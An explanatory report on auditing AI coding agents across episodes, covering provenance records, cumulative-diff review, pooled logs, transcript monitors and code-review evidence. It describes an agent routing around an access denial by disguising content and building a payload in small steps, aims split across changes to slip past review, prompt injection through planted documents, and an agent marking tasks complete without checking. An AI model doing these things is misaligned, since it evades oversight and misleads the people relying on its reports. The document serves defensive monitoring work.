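# Auditing AI agent work across episodes: provenance records, accumulated-change review, pooled logs and whole-codebase inspection

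## What auditing across episodes and instances means

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and tests, and submit its work to a team's shared codebase. Companies mostly check that work one piece at a time, with a reviewer reading one proposed change or a program scanning the log of one run. Auditing across episodes and instances means examining many of these pieces together, because a set of changes can do harm even when no single change does.

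### From task to merged code

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task from start to finish, such as repairing a sales report that fails every Monday. Tool makers often call it a *session*. The model works from its context, which consists of the task, standing instructions and whatever files it opens. It edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Then it submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared codebase. The reviewer, which may be a person, a program or both, gets a *diff*, the list of lines added and removed between two versions, usually with a short description that the agent also wrote. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it merges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. After approval, the change becomes part of the code that everyone builds on, including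 the next agent, and it remains there after the episode ends and its context is gone.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that the usual controls rely on the author still being around later. (Both work at JFrog, a software company, and are proposing their own record format.) When a person makes a commit, which is a saved set of changes, it carries their name, and a colleague can ask them months later what the change was for. After an agent's session, there is nobody to ask, and the commit doesn't name the model or tools that produced it. A prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that the agent reads, can also alter the result without appearing in the diff.

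The *transcript* of an episode can survive if someone keeps it. It is a log of the prompts, the tool calls with their results, and the model's reasoning where the tool records it. A transcript and a diff hold different information. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) published both for a 21,000-line program that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote from scratch over several weeks, with no human-written code or tests. In 14.3 percent of the events in which Claude generated code, the code had a real error that Claude's own tests later caught. Claude fixed those errors before committing the code, so they don't appear in the commit history. The percentage comes from a single project and may not carry over to others, but in any project the transcripts would hold information that the commit history lacks.

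Leith's project also shows that real sessions don't fit the definition of an episode neatly. It took 25 sessions, 210 commits and 678 user instructions, or about 27 instructions and more than eight commits per session. In Kainan and Hershman's worked example, by contrast, three sessions contributed to one commit.

An *artifact* is anything an agent leaves behind that others use, such as source code, a configuration file, a package or a dataset. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and many instances can work at once without seeing each other's context. A *monitor* is a program, usually itself a language model, that scores how suspicious an agent's activity is. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes two kinds of monitor that Anthropic runs. The online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it checked more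 than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The offline system analyzes activity afterwards. Anthropic says it designed the monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behavior that develops gradually across several agents.

### How much agents write, and how many run at once

The following figures are self-reported by companies that sell the AI models involved. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in April that AI now generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80 percent. Anthropic's leadership gave a higher estimate of over 90 percent, which also counts scripts, according to The Decoder.

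These shares are hard to compare. Kainan and Hershman note that Google's number and an older one from Microsoft (20 to 30 percent of the code in some repositories) measure different things. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that by October Pichai no longer considered the percentage meaningful and preferred to look at results. It reports that in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, the AI system that Google's engineers now use, they submitted 30 percent more changes and rolled back about a third fewer. Four weeks is a short time, and the figures don't isolate Argon's effect. Rollbacks also count only the mistakes that someone noticed, so they are a poor measure of harm that spreads over several changes.

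Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a count of agents running at once. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If the billion screened decisions all came from those agents, each made more than 1,000 a day. Many of the 30,000 may be idle at a given moment, since agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Anthropic figures cited in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. According to the same report, agents' total working hours passed those of humans in March 2026.

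Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor metrics like these. For now, the company is the only source for the numbers, but they are large enough to rule out auditing by one person who reads everything. Human reviewers are already under strain, as *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms.

### A hundred changes

In an invented example, a small service stores customer records and produces a weekly sales report. Over a few weeks, agents make 100 changes to it, each 200 lines long. The total, 20,000 lines, is close to the size of the program in Leith's study. Ninety-seven of the changes are harmless, alone or together. The other three are as follows.

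- Change 12 widens a permission. The reporting job could read only sales totals, and now it can read full customer records. The reason given is that the report kept failing because it couldn't reach a field it needed.
- Change 47 adds a network call. The job now sends its output to an outside service that tracks errors, because the team had been learning of failures days late.
- Change 83 removes a test. The test had been failing on and off and holding up everybody's merges. What it checked was that the job's output contained no customer details.

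The reviewer of change 12 sees a 200-line diff that fixes a broken report and includes a few lines about permissions. At this point no data leaves the service, and the test is still in place. The reviewer of change 47 sees a call to a reputable error tracker and, unless she remembers change 12, will assume that the job still handles only totals. The reviewer of change 83 sees the removal of an unreliable test and probably welcomes it. From then on the service can send customer records to an outside company without any test failing, but none of the three diffs shows this.

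The leak did not exist when change 12 came up for review. Change 83 created it, and by then two of its three parts were old code that nobody was proposing to touch. The third reviewer could in principle have found it, since she had access to the whole codebase. But she would have had to ask what the test had been protecting, then trace the job's permissions and network traffic, all for a change whose stated purpose was to stop a nuisance. Comparing changes with each other is also impractical, because a hundred changes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

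### Over time and side by side

In the example, the changes accumulate in one codebase over time, and the combined result is there at the end. Somebody who reads the right files in one sitting can find it without knowing how it got there.

Work also accumulates across instances that run in parallel, and the combined effect may not be visible in any one place. Suppose three instances make the three changes on the same afternoon, the first in a repository that holds the company's access rules, the second in the service itself, and the third in a separate collection of tests. Each repository looks fine on its own, and only someone who examines all three together sees the leak. Some accumulated effects never appear in the code. If 1,000 instances each look up ten customer records during their tasks, every transcript may look normal even though the instances have read 10,000 records in total.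 An auditor would have to compare the logs to notice.

The two directions mix in practice. Leith ran Claude sessions in parallel on the same project and relayed information between them by hand, for instance by telling one session that another had finished its commits. Leith added a category for such instructions to an existing scheme for classifying what users ask of coding assistants, which had none. Agents can also exchange information without a person in between, as about 1,200 did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

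### Split aims and drift

It is not yet clear whether anyone intended the leak. Someone may have wanted to get customer records out of the company and split the work into three parts that each looked harmless. Or three episodes may each have solved a separate, real problem and produced the leak as an unintended by-product, which is called *drift*. The final code can be identical in both cases, line for line.

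An aim split across episodes needs some way to carry over from one to the next, because the agent's context doesn't last. A person can hold the plan and hand out the tasks, whether an insider or an outsider who plants instructions in text that the agents will read. An agent can also leave notes for later agents, which is normal practice. In Leith's project, Claude kept a running to-do list and a note of known limitations, and the user once asked it to save material in a file for another session. A plan could be passed on the same way. It is also conceivable that copies of one model, which share the same training, would each tend toward the same aim without communicating, leaving no message for an auditor to find.

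Drift can also come from ordinary mistakes, because agents are often wrong about the code they work on. Leith checked Claude's factual statements to the user against the software and found at least one inaccuracy in roughly one of every four or five responses. Accuracy was lowest, at 79.4 percent, when Claude was proposing a design fix. So the agent could sincerely but wrongly call the test redundant in its description of change 83, and a reviewer who relied on that description would repeat the mistake.

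What an auditor can hope to find, and where, depends on which of the two has happened. Someone who splits an aim can choose the pieces to get past the review they expect, but the plan may leave traces outside the code, such as a passage of reasoning in a transcript or the same requester behind all three tasks. Drift leaves no such traces. The three transcripts are honest, and a monitor that scores them for suspicion should pass them all, so someone has to examine the resulting code to find the drift. That examination would also catch the result of a split aim, but it might not show that anyone had planned it. The company needs to know, because repairing the code is enough after an accident, but after a deliberate leak it also has to find out what else the same person or agent touched.

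### The proposed answers

Four measures let auditors examine more than a single change or episode. Provenance records, attached to each artifact, list the agent, model, inputs, tools and approvals that produced it, so that someone with doubts about change 47 can trace where it came from. In accumulated-change review, an auditor reads the *cumulative diff*, the net difference between the present codebase and the *audited baseline*, which is the last version that an audit accepted. The permission, the network call and the missing test all appear together in that diff. Log pooling combines *weak signals* from many transcripts. A weak signal is an observation that raises suspicion a little but would not justify an alert alone. Whole-codebase inspection periodically examines what the code does now, without considering its history.

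Two alternatives avoid the need for auditing across episodes. One is to review each piece of work more strictly. A strict enough reviewer would have refused change 12 under the old security rule that a program should get only the access it needs, which would have removed the first part of the leak. The other is to limit agents' work to the company's *audit capacity*, the amount of agent work that the available people, computing and money can examine to a stated standard. If the team behind the sales report can examine 40 changes properly in the time its agents take to write 100, it merges only 40.

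## The case for reviewing each change and each episode well

*The End of Code Review* (2026) traces code review to Fagan's 1976 paper on inspections at IBM, which prescribed separate stages for planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Most teams now use a much lighter process, in which one or a few colleagues read a diff, comment on it and approve it. They still review one change at a time, with good reason.

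### Why one change at a time

The most obvious reason to review changes individually is that a person can hold 200 lines in mind and check what each one does, but runs out of attention well before 20,000. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a set of changes. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers are also more likely to miss something critical when a pull request mixes unrelated tasks. An auditor who reads a hundred changes as one long diff faces both problems.

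Automated reviewers may have the same weakness. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for its own review tool, which found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines. That is less than one issue per 130 lines in the large pull requests and more than one per 100 in the small ones. This could be because the tool examines large changes less closely, but large changes may also contain more repetitive code.

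Timing matters too. When a change comes up for review, the person who set the task is usually still working on it, and the agent's session may still be open. The reviewer can ask why the reporting job needs full customer records and get the change revised within the hour. Six weeks later an auditor has to reconstruct the answer from whatever records exist. Reviewers seem to value that human contact. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents put more weight on the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, and on the size of the change, than on the usual cues about authorship. (These are answers to a questionnaire, and what people do in an actual review may differ.)

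A fault is also easiest to remove before anyone builds on it. Once change 12 has merged, other agents may write code that relies on the wider permission, and whoever withdraws it has to repair that code as well. Early refusal is especially useful against an aim split across changes, because a leak that needs three changes fails if a reviewer rejects any one of them. If each reviewer had a 40 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, all three changes would pass only about one time in five. Review is less likely to stop the leak in the invented example, because changes 47 and 83 gave their reviewers little reason to refuse, and if the same model reviews all three, its mistakes won't be independent.

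Finally, reviewing each change makes a specific person accountable for each approval. The respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* wanted clear human accountability for generated code, and a named approver on a 200-line change provides it in a way that one sign-off on three months of changes does not. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance among the other purposes of review, and a team that stopped reading individual changes would have to achieve these some other way.

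### A monitor for each episode

A diff contains only the result of an episode. A company can check how the agent produced that result by running a monitor over the transcript. OpenAI described such a system for its internal coding agents in March 2026, and *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains how it works.

The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. In standard deployments it receives the full conversation, including user and developer messages, the agent's replies, its written reasoning, and every tool call with its output. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it reviews the session for behavior that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate. Less than 0.1 percent of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, is not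 monitored. Because the monitor runs after the session, it can't block an action, though OpenAI hopes eventually to check actions before they happen.

One case illustrates how seeing the whole episode helps a monitor. After an agent met an "Access is denied" error, it tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong, before switching to a permitted approach. A check on individual commands might have passed every step, but the transcript contained all of them. OpenAI found that its developer prompt had encouraged the behavior and reworded the prompt, after which similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. If the agent had spread the same steps over three sessions, each transcript would have contained only some of the steps.

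OpenAI also uses automated code review, which *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a check on output that complements the monitoring of reasoning and actions. In a presentation with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's review model covers all of the company's internal pull requests and that over 80 percent of developer reactions to it were positive. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, so if the model misses an error while writing code, it may miss it again in review.

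### What the alert counts can show

The transcript monitor reviewed tens of millions of episodes in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (the sustained pursuit of a hidden aim).

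A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one properly. It is hard to see how else a small team could monitor tens of millions of episodes.

Zero alerts at the highest level can mean that there were no such cases or that the monitor missed them. If the monitor catches half of such cases, five cases would have about a 97 percent chance of setting off at least one alert, so the absence of alerts would be reassuring. If it catches one in a hundred, it would take about 345 cases to reach the same probability. Interpreting zero alerts therefore requires knowing the share of cases the monitor misses, which OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet measure confidently on real traffic.

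OpenAI does have some indirect evidence. According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. But employees can only report what they notice, which is likely to be the conspicuous cases. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, although OpenAI notes that the test was easier than real deployment in several respects. Ordinary traffic is also a poor test. OpenAI uses synthetic cases to evaluate the safety of Auto-review, a separate program that decides whether agents may act outside their restricted environment, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. The transcript monitor may likewise have had little to catch in months of quiet traffic.

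### Two years of review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well per-change review works under a heavy workload. The study uses a mid-sized business-software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

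Early adopters were already far more productive than other developers, so the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, which removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as holidays or the mandate. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* design. It is *staggered* because developers started in different months, which helps separate the effect of the tools from the effect of any one date. The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Adopters showed no upward trend before they started, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

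Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. In the main estimate, AI adoption and accumulated use account for a 1.46-fold increase. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the effect of adoption is not statistically significant under one alternative method.

The review figures are company-wide trends that He and colleagues report descriptively, not results from this design, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

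| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but silently approved roughly twice as many pull requests. That is how silent approvals could rise in number while staying level as a share of all pull requests. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

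Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-written pull request merged, its author was somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days, but was also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same margin. These authors were more active overall and did not spend an unusual share of their effort on bug fixes.

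### Two readings of the flat lines

A defender of per-change review would call this a success. Volume tripled, the share that people commented on fell by about half, and nothing broke that would have shown up in the company's records. Automated reviewers apparently took over part of the work without letting through a large amount of bad code.

A skeptic would answer that these measures can't detect slow accumulation, because people revert or fix only the problems they notice, as with Google's rollbacks. The three changes behind the leaked customer records would have prompted neither a revert nor a fix, since each worked as intended. He et al. concede that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

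Human comments may also never have done much to prevent reverts, in which case losing half of them would barely change the revert rate. *The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents make human inspection obsolete. It cites researchers at Microsoft who concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind and are valuable mainly for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. The company's figures fit all three accounts, but they count against a collapse in quality, which many people would have predicted from the coverage numbers alone.

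The picture is similar outside this company. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Sixty-one percent got no review, and AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest, though much of this reflects projects that rarely review anything. In projects with both AI and human authors, a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the AI-written pull requests and 31 percent of the human-written ones, by the study's counts. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes in these projects were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. A record that a human took part in a review is thus weak evidence that the human assessed the code.

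### How many faults a reviewer finds

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in real code, so researchers have to start from known ones. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took bugs that developers had found and fixed, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They restored the project to its state at that point and had an AI agent review the change without telling it there was a bug. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 such tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at one large company.

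The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9 percent of the open-source tasks, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. People scored 50 percent, but only because of how the researchers built the test. Half of the bugs came from human review comments, so people automatically scored 100 percent on those, and half came from reports after the merge, on which they automatically scored zero. More tellingly, Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the bugs that had reached the merged code.

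Adding those to everything the human reviewers caught gives a combined rate of 82.1 percent. This calculation assumes that people review as well alongside an AI as they do alone, but Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that casts doubt on this. In it, AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

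The benchmark supports the argument for small changes. The odds of detecting a bug fell by about 40 percent for each standard deviation increase in the log of a change's size, and they fell further when a change mixed several kinds of files. But per-change review is weaker at finding bugs that a reviewer can confirm only by checking other files, knowing the project or running the program, such as the leak in the sales report. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff. Fewer than a quarter of the bugs in the private codebases were visible in the diff, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects, and performance on the private codebases dropped by up to 25.5 percent.

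When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2 percent. In a task from Selenium, a browser-automation project, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. An agent that writes a change usually writes the comments and description too.

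Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave reviewers the harder job of catching wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework, at three levels of effort. The best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches, and the worst accepted 43. Reviewers raised fewer false alarms, rejecting between 2 and 7 of the 35 correct patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, the best setting raises the share of correct patches from 83 percent before review to 91 percent among those it accepts, a useful but modest gain. Repeating a review may not help much, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on all 20 patches it reviewed twice.

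The misses may be less serious than they look, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require what the stricter test checks. Some of the accepted patches could therefore be acceptable. Two of the three authors also belong to Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before every push.

Company figures look better, partly because they measure other things. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it introduced its automated reviewer. InfoQ reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect. By the engineers' own judgment, then, the tool raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how many faults it missed. The two tests with known faults suggest that the best AI reviewers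 still miss somewhere between a quarter and a half of the faults in one pass. Yang and colleagues would allow merging without a human only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

### Whether a better reviewer would be enough

AI reviewers are improving quickly, and defenders of per-change review can argue from that. Every accumulated fault like the one in the example is completed by one last change. At change 83, a capable reviewer with access to the project's history could have rejected the test's removal, and the leak would never have existed. On this view, auditing across episodes makes up for reviewers who aren't good enough yet.

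Reviewers do better with more context. Trębacz found that a reviewer with access to the whole repository clearly outperforms one with only the diff. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) got the best results on 1,438 Go code reviews by combining neighboring code with examples of similar past changes. Yang and colleagues propose also giving reviewers a lasting memory built from design documents, agent sessions, earlier reviews and past incidents.

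More context can also mislead reviewers. *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant retrieved material as a significant cause of wrong review comments. *PRWeaver* (2026) tests reviewers on malicious aims split across several pull requests. Access to project history raised detection by 4 to 11 percentage points when reviewers took one change at a time, but reviewers given the whole sequence at once did worse as the number of harmless changes in it grew.

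The argument from the last change also fails in three cases, however good the reviewer is. The first is when agents spread the changes over several repositories, so no single repository's history contains all the parts. The second is harm that never enters the code, which an auditor can find only by pooling the logs. The third is drift in which no single change completes the harm. If a hundred edits each make a service slightly harder to understand, there is no particular edit that a reviewer ought to refuse.

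The two sides do disagree about the remaining case, a single codebase whose full history the reviewer can search. To catch change 83 reliably, the reviewer has to check how every change combines with everything merged before it, which for a hundred changes amounts to a hundred audits across episodes. Defenders of per-change review think a good enough model can do that at every merge and stop the leak before it goes live. Their opponents would audit the combined changes once and accept that the result may come weeks late.

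## The case for recording where every artifact came from

An auditor who wants to judge related changes together first has to find them. Suppose that three months after change 83, someone notices the sales-report job sending data to an outside company. *Git blame*, the standard command for finding which commit last touched a line, identifies change 47, its date and the account that submitted it. The auditor also wants to know who asked for the network call, what the agent had read before writing it, and what else came from the same source, but the commit doesn't record any of this. Supporters of provenance records argue that a later audit can gather the related changes only if each line has been linked from the start to the episode that produced it.

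Timing is a poor substitute for such a link. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), both of Intel, studied 45 episodes (102,233 log records) of one developer's work with a coding agent. They found 24 pairs of episodes in which the second read a file that the first had been the last to write. A rule that links episodes when one starts within ten minutes of another's end caught only six of those pairs. The median gap between writing a file and reading it in another episode was 8.8 days. The authors matched files by path, not content, so some of the 24 links may be spurious.

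Reconstructing events by hand is also slow. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging tool for agents, cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. The attack took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Reading them at one a minute would take about twelve days without a break. According to Kuan, Hugging Face called manual reconstruction impractical and said that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved.

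### Making a log hard to alter

The basic tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's content. With a hash function such as SHA-256, changing one character of a transcript changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. An auditor who has a transcript's hash can therefore check later that she is reading the same transcript.

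A hash alone doesn't link a transcript to anything else, such as the commit that the episode produced. To record that link, a program writes a statement that the episode with this transcript hash produced the commit with that hash, and signs it with a private key. A signed statement like this is called an *attestation*. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key's holder signed exactly this statement. Kainan and Hershman point out that the statement may still be false or leave out relevant facts.

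The entries in a log also need protection as a sequence, or someone could remove or reorder them. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H( h(i−1) ‖ e(i) )

Here e(i) is the entry at position i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing entry 500 changes h(500) and every later hash. Khan and Kumar K S tested this on a log of 42,398 events by altering the status of one entry in the middle. The check detected the change, and verifying the whole chain took about a third of a second on a laptop.

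None of this helps if the agent can edit the log before the hashing or use the signing key itself, because the chain would then preserve a false entry as reliably as a true one. Kainan and Hershman therefore put the log store and the key outside the reach of any tool the agent can call. (An agent may still find ways to falsify what the recorder sees, which is a separate problem.)

An operator who holds the whole log can still cheat by deleting Tuesday's entries and recomputing all the later hashes, and the result will look consistent. Help Net Security describes a remedy in which an outside *witness* periodically stores the count of entries and the latest hash, known as the head of the chain. Suppose the witness stores a count of 42,398 and the head on Friday. If the operator later removes ten of Tuesday's entries, the rebuilt chain won't have the same hash at position 42,398. The witness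 never needs to see the content, so a company can give this job to an outsider without showing anyone its code.

A witness protects only the entries that existed at its last visit. If it visits daily, the operator has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. The witness also can't detect events that were never logged, because there is no entry to compare. A company can act as its own witness, but that gives its customers no more reason to trust the log. Kuan has a financial interest in this argument, since he plans to fund his tool by selling a hosted witness service.

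### What in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore contribute

Software companies developed most of these methods before coding agents existed, to protect the steps between source code and the package that users install. Kainan and Hershman reuse three of them.

With *in-toto*, whoever carries out a step, such as running the tests or building the package, signs a record of it. A verifier can then check that the files a user receives came from the expected steps. The project later defined a general format for attestations, with a subject (the artifact, identified by its hash), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). *SLSA*, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, uses that format for claims about builds, such as which source code and build system produced a package. *Sigstore* makes signing easier by tying a short-lived key to an identity the developer already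 has, such as an email account, so the developer doesn't have to guard a secret key for years. It also records each signature in a log that anyone can inspect.

These tools cover build steps and finished packages. A company can use them to show that a package came from a particular commit, but they have no standard way to state which agent sessions affected that commit. A *bill of materials*, the list of components inside a product, has the same limitation. When somebody discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search these lists for every product that contains it, but can't use them to find out which session added the library or whether a person approved it.

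### Three ways to record agents' work

In January 2026, Cursor, the maker of a code editor, published *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format for this purpose that is open for comments. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the format's supporters. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rates the format "Assess" and reports early interest from teams.

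An Agent Trace record lists the files in a change. For each file, it gives the conversations that contributed, the range of lines each one produced, and usually the model and an address where the conversation is stored. To trace a line, an auditor uses *git blame* to find the revision that last changed it, fetches the record for that revision and file, and finds the range that includes the line. Because later edits shift line numbers, a range can also include a hash of its content so that a program can find the code after it moves.

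But the format requires very little. The address, the model and the revision are all optional, and the smallest valid record in Cursor's specification shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. An auditor can't trace that record to an episode. The specification has no signatures, and its examples use a fast hash called murmur3, which is good enough for locating moved code but doesn't protect against deliberate forgery.

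Kainan and Hershman propose a stricter format, Agentic Process Evidence. A recorder outside the agent captures each session and uploads the log. When the work becomes a commit, the recorder signs an in-toto statement that names the commit as its subject and cites every contributing log by address and SHA-256 hash. A gate at the merge or deployment stage then blocks any commit whose record is missing or fails verification. The design comes from a vendor whose package-storage product could also store these records, and the paper does not report the system in operation. The format also links logs only to whole commits, so if three sessions contributed to one commit, the auditor gets three logs but no indication of which session wrote which line. Kainan and Hershman suggest combining their format in future with Agent Trace, which provides line-level links but does not sign them.

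*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) is a working tool that traces a line of code back to its prompt. It saves a hidden snapshot of the files just before and just after each edit by an agent, so the difference between the two contains only the agent's work. When the developer commits, the tool links the commit to its snapshots through a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without altering it. The developer can then click a line in the editor to see the conversation that led to it.

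Deciding how much of the conversation to show for a line of code is a design problem. Two older tools, Git AI and Cursor Blame, link a line to the entire session, even when most of that session dealt with other work. Another, PromptTrace, links a line to a single prompt, which may be no more than "go ahead". Tracybot groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it. For Claude Code and Codex, it can't identify the planning prompts directly, so it includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. It also keeps earlier conversations about a line, so a later edit doesn't hide them. In the evaluation, seven people discussed a demonstration and 24 judged screenshots, but none used the tool, so nobody knows yet whether it helps an auditor find anything.

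### A record for change 47

The record for the invented change 47 in Kainan and Hershman's format might contain the following, with field names in plain words and hashes shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | commit 7d2e…91 |
| Task | ticket OPS-212, "We learn of failed reports days late" |
| Agent and model | coding agent 3.2, example-model-4 |
| Session log | session 0311, SHA-256 c49a…07 |
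| Tools | read file, write file, run tests, fetch web page |
| Documents read | setup guide for the error tracker, SHA-256 18fe…b2 |
| Owner | m.keller |
| Reviewer | j.osei |
| Start and end | 3 June, 10:14 to 10:31 |
| Signed by | the recording service |

The auditor traces the network call to the commit, the commit to this record, and the record to session log 0311. She computes the log's hash and compares it with c49a…07. If they match, she can read the request in the ticket and the agent's reason for sending the job's whole output to the error tracker, which may have been an instruction in the setup guide.

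She can then search for every merged commit whose sessions read the document with the hash 18fe…b2, which she could not do from the commit history. If changes 12 and 83 are on that list, an outsider may have planted instructions in the guide, and she should read all three changes together. She might also search by owner or ticket. If the three changes have no document, owner or ticket in common, drift becomes the more likely explanation, although someone careful could have kept the tasks apart. The published design indexes records by tool, agent software, model and server, so searching by document or owner would require adding those fields to the index.

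Nothing in the record itself looks wrong. The auditor in this story already suspected the network call, and without that suspicion she would have had no reason to open this record among a hundred. (A company could also use these fields to sort changes into groups before anyone suspects anything, which is part of accumulated-change review.)

### What the records capture and how much space they take

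Of the 15 errors that Leith found in Claude's transcripts but not in the commit history, eight were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three, Claude changed the code correctly but did not update something that depended on it. A search was not enough to find these errors, because Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail. In the log, this looks the same as a real mistake, with a failed test, an edit and then a pass. Another model had to read Claude's narration to tell the two apart, and a person then checked each case the model had classified as an error.

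Logs are also less complete than they look. By default, Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days, and Leith lost some before noticing. In Khan and Kumar K S's data, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never took effect, so a log of requests alone would include changes that didn't happen. The agent's own progress reports are even weaker evidence. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing files, the study's rule-based classifier found 186 with no check between the edit and the completion mark.

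The storage needs are modest. The raw transcripts of the developer's 45 episodes, spread over more than five months, took up 76.1 megabytes. At that rate, 800 developers would produce about 61 gigabytes in the same period. The hash-chained log that Khan and Kumar K S built from the transcripts took up 15.2 megabytes, or 20 percent of the original. It is smaller because it omits all prompts, commands and outputs, so an auditor can use it to verify the order of events but not to find out why they happened.

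They had a good reason to leave the content out. In 16 of the 45 episodes, the transcripts contained strings that looked like passwords or access tokens, 1,326 records in all. The agent had often repeated a secret in its own messages or passed it into a command. An auditor who can read every prompt can therefore read credentials, and stored transcripts are an attractive target for thieves. A company can remove the secrets, but it has to do so before computing the hash, because a transcript edited later would no longer match its hash.

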